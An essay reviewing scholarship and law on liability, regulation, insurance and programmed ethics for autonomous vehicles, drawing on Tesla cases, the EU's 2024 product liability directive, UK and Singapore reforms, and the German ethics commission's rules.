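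When Marchant wrote in mid-2025, no manufacturer of autonomous vehicles had publicly committed to any of the safety standards. Courts give less weight to a standard that an industry has not widely adopted, so these standards still give a claimant fairly weak support. There was also no independent certification, which leaves a jury to decide whether a company complied. Because industry experts make up most of the committees that write the standards, a claimant can argue that the standards are too lenient. Marchant, who chairs a standards group on AI governance, thinks the experts' knowledge and the presence of outsiders limit that bias.

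UL 4600 does not prescribe a particular engineering method either. A court can verify that a developer has made a safety case, but experts may still disagree about whether the case is any good. The standards have only partly filled the gap that Lim identified.

### Tesla in court

Juries have had little help from such standards in reaching their decisions. Tesla won two trials over Autopilot crashes in California in 2023, but lost a much larger case in Miami in August 2025. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Electrek, describes the crash behind the Miami case. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

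The jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The punitive damages, where Marchant thinks complying with standards helps most, were 82% of the total.

The jury found that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately, so ordinary jurors can evidently be persuaded that a software-based system was at fault. But the case is only a partial answer to Lim. Autopilot is driver assistance, so the jurors could weigh Tesla's blame against that of a driver who had plainly stopped watching. They could also judge the warnings without understanding how the software worked. Jurors would have much less on which to base a verdict if nobody had been at the wheel.

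Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending in July 2026. That month the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court counts only Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, the limit would be about $129 million. If it counts the victims' full compensation, roughly $130 million, the punitive award is already below the limit.

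Tesla has settled other cases before trial. *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports a settlement over a fatal 2023 crash that had led to a federal defect investigation. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving was a driver assistance system too. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company settled over another death in 2023, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck. A Model S had hit one in Culver City, California, in January 2018, so the hazard was not new to Tesla. Settlements may compensate the families, but they leave no ruling on what careful software design requires.

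### The new EU directive

The European Union has gone further than the American courts to address the problem of proof. When Lim wrote, its product liability law was a 1985 directive that required the claimant to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product. A producer could escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Lim discusses the EU's rules, but Žolnerčíková criticises her for relying on guidelines from 2014 and leaving out a 2017 European Parliament report and an April 2018 European Commission paper on liability for new technologies.

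Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 rules, expressly treats software as a product, whether the developer supplies it inside a car or separately. A company that makes a defective component, including software, can be liable alongside the manufacturer that integrated it into the car. This largely answers Seng's objection about developers. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that come from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

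The rules on proof address Lim's worry most directly. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as a car's logs. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must presume the same if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can then try to rebut the presumption.

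Suppose a robotaxi in Paris hits a pedestrian whom its sensors detected five seconds earlier. Under the 1985 rules, her lawyers might have needed to explain what went wrong inside the trained model. Under the new rules, they can ask for the logs and argue that a car which detects someone in good time and still hits her is probably defective. The developer would have to produce evidence that the car was not defective. It could still use the defence based on the state of scientific and technical knowledge, except in countries that restrict it. That defence could matter in unusual situations, but a developer could hardly use it for a pedestrian crossing in the middle of a street.

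Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products, so for years the claimant's burden of proof may depend on when the car went on sale.

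## Regulation, insurance and ethical choices programmed in advance

Courts judge driving software only after a crash, and Lim finds no settled standard for them to apply. A regulator can act earlier by keeping a car off the road until its developer has shown that it is safe. Lim's fifth chapter, "The road less travelled for regulators", covers regulation, and Seng reports that she argues for active regulation of both semi-autonomous and autonomous vehicles. Including semi-autonomous vehicles matters because rules written only for driverless cars would not have covered Tesla's Autopilot, which was on in the fatal crashes at Williston and Mountain View.

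### American and German models

According to Žolnerčíková, the chapter deals mostly with software and draws on US laws, the EU's product liability directive and Germany's Road Traffic Act. The American and German approaches differed sharply in 2018. Congress had passed no law on autonomous vehicles, so the states made their own rules and NHTSA relied largely on voluntary guidance. In Arizona, weak oversight of testing contributed to the Tempe crash.

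Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow highly and fully automated driving functions if drivers use them as intended. The driver may look away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over when the system signals, or when the system obviously can no longer handle the driving. The car must also record when control passes between the driver and the system. A court can easily check whether a car has such a recorder, and after a crash the record shows whether the driver or the system was in control.

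Žolnerčíková complains that Lim never explains why she chose these countries. Britain and Australia, whose standards of care Lim applies to the crashes, are missing from the fifth chapter, and the sixth considers only German ethical guidelines. Žolnerčíková expected the book to include the Netherlands, which led an index of countries' readiness for autonomous vehicles. She also names Canada, China, Japan, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore as places with rules in force or in preparation, and worries that an uninformed reader would think no such rules existed. She faults the book for leaving out the newer EU documents on liability.

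These omissions weaken the chapter more as a survey than as an argument. Lim could argue for active regulation from two well-chosen countries, and Germany was a sensible choice because it had legislated early. But unless she explains her choices, readers can't tell whether other countries' experience would have supported the opposite conclusion. Singapore is the strangest omission, since Lim works there.

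### Insurance and criminal liability

The book largely leaves out insurance and criminal liability. Seng regrets this because he thinks both need settling before the public will accept autonomous vehicles. Žolnerčíková notes that Lim does not discuss alternatives to liability for dealing with losses, and refers readers to work on no-fault compensation. By 2025, Lim was listing insurance law in relation to AI among her research areas.

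Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 shows what is missing. Suppose a driverless car breaks a cyclist's wrist and her claim is worth £8,000. If a human had been driving, the driver's insurer would probably have settled. Morgan, in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, says that cases against human drivers seldom need expert witnesses, because courts treat a driver's fault as a matter of common sense. But a car is property and cannot commit a tort, so without a driver the cyclist would have to pursue the manufacturer or the developer. An expert on driving software could easily cost more than her claim is worth.

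Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an injured person only has to show that the insured car caused the accident while driving itself. The insurer compensates them and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the developer, but the compensation doesn't depend on whether the insurer succeeds.

The insurer still has to prove that the software was defective or its developer careless, which is the problem Lim identified, but it is in a much better position to try. If it has paid out on 50 similar crashes at £8,000 each, it has £400,000 at stake and can justify spending £100,000 on experts. Morgan calls the Act a hurried, "sticking-plaster solution" that moves the difficulties onto insurers without solving them. But he sees value in it, because insurers can combine claims, choose their test cases and charge more for riskier cars, which makes them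 indirect regulators. If enough of these cases reached judgment, they could produce some of the software standards that Lim found lacking.

Morgan also objects that the Act treats victims unequally. A pedestrian hit by a human driver must prove fault, while one hit by an autonomous vehicle need not, even if the injuries and the risk were the same. Germany largely avoids this difference because its Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper liable up to a limit without proof of fault, whether a person or the vehicle itself was driving.

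Insurance does not settle whether anyone deserves punishment. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, explain why it is hard to prosecute people who were not at the wheel. Criminal negligence depends on what someone foresaw or should have foreseen, and machine learning makes a car's behaviour hard to predict. Many people also contribute to the system, so no single person may have been careless enough to convict.

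Giannini and Kwik compare proposals from Singapore, France and Britain, including immunity for users, new legal roles such as the "user-in-charge", and offences for producers who mislead users about what a system can do. Britain has since legislated along these lines. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, and a company that hides or falsifies safety information commits an offence. In Singapore, the Singapore Academy of Law's *Report on Criminal Liability, Robotics and AI Systems* covers both deliberate harm and serious harm that nobody intended.

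### Britain's safety standard

Lim called for active regulation before most of these reforms, but there is no evidence that her book caused them. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which helped prepare the 2024 Act, appointed her to an advisory panel on digital assets, and her work for the Singapore Academy of Law's reform committee was about online gaming. Her CV lists no appointment to advise on vehicle law.

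The 2024 Act followed a four-year review by the English and Scottish law commissions. The government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes three stages of control. Officials first check that a type of vehicle meets technical standards. They then decide whether to authorise it as self-driving, which requires that it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. Once vehicles are on the road, a regulator monitors their safety data and can enforce compliance, and independent investigators can examine incidents.

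The safety standard is set in a statement of principles. Ministers must frame it so that autonomous vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and road safety as a whole improves. The law commissions had also considered two other benchmarks, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault and the average human driver. A careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver, so Waymo's crash figures, which compare its cars with all drivers, do not directly show that its cars would meet the British standard.

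In June 2026, the government proposed that the cars should match careful and competent drivers but need not exceed them. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had considered this too low for machines that don't get tired. The government replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard. It also feared that a stricter British rule would go beyond a planned United Nations regulation and delay the cars' safety benefits. This is a reasonable argument for the first authorisations, but it becomes weaker as the cars improve, because the standard would not require them to do better than a careful human even when they easily could.

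The proposed test is based on a car's behaviour, such as how it controls its speed, anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules, treats other road users and adapts to conditions. Two government agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use. This partly addresses Lim's worry about software, because an examiner can see whether a car gives way to a pedestrian without knowing anything about the model inside it.

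But a driving test shows less about software than about a person. Someone who handles ordinary traffic well for 40 minutes can usually work out what a row of cones means. Waymo's cars also handle ordinary traffic well, yet they kept entering closed freeway lanes until California barred them from its freeways. The British regulator's powers after authorisation may therefore matter more than the test. The minister must also assess the fleet's performance every year.

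The UK system is still incomplete. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a law firm's summary, lists ten draft principles and a closing date for comments of 9 September 2026. By August, the first operational parts of the Act had taken effect, providing a legal basis for taxi- and bus-style services, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. The government expects the full framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

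### Singapore's slower route

Singapore's first rules for autonomous cars covered trials. In September 2020, the Singapore Academy of Law's reform committee published a report on civil liability for accidents involving these cars. The law firm CMS summarises the report's three options as negligence, product liability and a no-fault scheme in which manufacturers would pay for any harm their cars caused.

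The committee saw much the same difficulties as Lim in proving claims under both negligence and product liability. It added that a car's overlapping safety systems make it costly to find out which one failed. A no-fault scheme would be simpler for victims, but most manufacturers are outside Singapore and might refuse to pay into a common fund. According to CMS, the committee concluded that keeping negligence seemed preferable. This is surprising if software is as hard to judge as Lim thinks, though the alternatives also had serious problems.

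From 4 May to 30 June 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Transport consulted on a dedicated Autonomous Vehicles Act, which it hopes to bring to Parliament in 2027. Hamzah (2026), in *AVs on Singapore roads*, reports that the ministry wants responsibility to shift from individuals to companies as the cars become driverless. The technology firm would need a licence and would have to show that it is competent, while the fleet operator would be responsible for maintenance and software updates.

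One of the ministry's three options for compensation is a "victim-first" model much like Britain's, in which the autonomous vehicle's insurer pays in full and then seeks to recover the money from others. The ministry warns that premiums could rise if insurers struggle to do so. It also shares Morgan's concern about treating autonomous and conventional vehicles differently. Operators might take less care if victims of autonomous vehicles had stronger protection, and some drivers might prefer to hit an autonomous vehicle because the insurance payout would be easier to get. But the ministry thinks generous treatment could be justified while the technology is new and needs public confidence.

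A crash in January 2026 shows why the ministry also asked about handovers between car and human. An autonomous vehicle on a mapping run in Punggol detected an object that was not on the road and moved into the next lane as a precaution. The safety operator took over but could not complete the manoeuvre in time, and the vehicle hit a road divider. Morgan points out that someone who has only been watching may be unable to understand the situation and react as quickly as someone who was already driving. A law that blamed the operator just for being in control when the vehicle hit the divider could therefore require faster reactions than people can manage.

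### The German ethics rules

Lim's sixth chapter is about choices that developers make long before any crash. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. Philosophers use the problem to ask when it is permissible to sacrifice one person to save several. Writers on self-driving cars replace the tram with a car that cannot stop in time.

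Žolnerčíková reports that Lim goes beyond this problem by analysing in detail the guidelines of the German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). Its 14 members included a former constitutional judge as chair, lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's 20 rules start from the principle that the authorities should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving. Under the rules, developers should then design the cars to avoid dilemmas, for instance by driving defensively or operating only where conditions are manageable.

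Four rules apply when an accident is unavoidable:

- The car must put human life first, accepting damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people.
- Developers must not try to standardise true dilemmas, such as one life against another, because the right decision depends on the situation.
- The car must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
- People who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

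The commission knew that even the first of these rules could cause harm. Hitting a tanker instead of a person might cause an oil spill, and damage to a power grid could hurt many people. It kept the rule because it was feasible and would reduce harm in most cases.

The commission prohibits offsetting victims against one another but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It reconciles the two positions by comparing such programming to compulsory vaccination. Before anyone sets out, nobody knows who will be in the car's path, so a policy that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it eventually harms. This reasoning would not justify swerving onto a pavement to kill one bystander instead of three people in the road, because the bystander was not in danger until the car turned. If all four were already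 in danger, saving the most people would seem reasonable, but the commission could not agree on such cases and recommended further study.

### Can a programmer obey the rule on age?

Lim tests whether such rules are enforceable by considering how much control a programmer has over different kinds of software. One example is the ban on choosing victims by age, which would apply if a car could not stop and would hit either a child or an older man. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, rejects any programming that would make the car "hit the man with the walking frame".

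A planner with hand-written rules might multiply the probability of hitting someone by a score for the expected harm, and choose the path with the lower result. Suppose a child is on one path and a man is on the other, and each path carries a 50% chance of a collision. If a programmer has set the harm score at 2 for children and 1 for adults, the child's path scores 1 and the man's scores 0.5, so the car steers towards the man. An inspector who reads the code can find the line that doubles the score for children and order the developer to delete it. Both paths then score 0.5, and the car must choose on another basis, such as which path leaves more room to brake.

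Age can affect a programmed choice even when the program doesn't use it as an input. Older people are more likely to die from the same impact, so a car programmed to take the path with the lowest risk of death would steer towards a child rather than an older person. But an inspector could still examine the calculation and challenge it.

Suppose the developer has trained a single model to turn camera images into steering, using recordings of human drivers. If those drivers usually swerved away from children, the model may have learned to do the same, even though no line of code refers to age. Removing age labels from the training data would not prevent this, because the model can still respond to height, posture or a walking frame.

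The programmer still has some control here, though less. She could run 10,000 simulated crashes in which the car must hit one of the two people, swapping their positions in half of them to cancel out any effect of left and right. If age made no difference, the car would hit the older man about 5,000 times, and chance would rarely shift that figure by more than 100. If it hit him 5,600 times, she would know that the model's output depended on which person was which. She could change the training data and test again, but she could not simply delete the preference. Her result would also hold only for situations like those she had simulated.

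The rule can therefore be enforced under machine learning, but as a limit on what the car does in tests instead of a ban on a line of code. This difference has mattered legally since 2021, when Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to require that a driverless car's accident-avoidance system provide for no weighting of human lives by personal characteristics. The amendment clearly forbids the programmer's doubled score, but it is less clear whether a system "provides for" a preference that it picked up from examples and that nobody wanted. Under the commission's own rules, self-learning systems must not undermine the other rules, which suggests that developers should check a model for such preferences before releasing it. But that rule seems aimed mainly at systems that keep learning while they drive.

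Giannini and Kwik's work on criminal law can be read as a serious reply to Lim's test, although they were not responding to her. They argue that deliberate targeting is an easy case whatever the software. Someone who intentionally programs a car to hit members of a particular ethnic group is using the car as a tool, and is no less guilty because the tool is sophisticated. The same would apply to someone who deliberately trained a model to spare the young. Machine learning may make the intention harder to prove, but limited control over the model, which matters most when nobody intended the result, does not excuse the programmer.

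Driving algorithms can discriminate even when the car doesn't have to choose between victims. Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *An examination of discrimination and safety and liability risks*, treat discrimination as a general risk of these algorithms (the first author is Hazel Lim, not Hannah Yee-Fen Lim). If a car's software failed to detect 3% of children but only 2% of adults at the same distance, children would face a 50% higher risk of going undetected.

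Giannini and Kwik also point out that "the programmer" is several people. One team may label the images, another train the model and a third test it, while a manager approves the release. None of them might have enough control to prevent the difference in detection rates, but their employer could measure it and delay the release. The British Act and the Singaporean proposals place duties on companies, so they suit this problem better than a test that considers only what an individual programmer can control.
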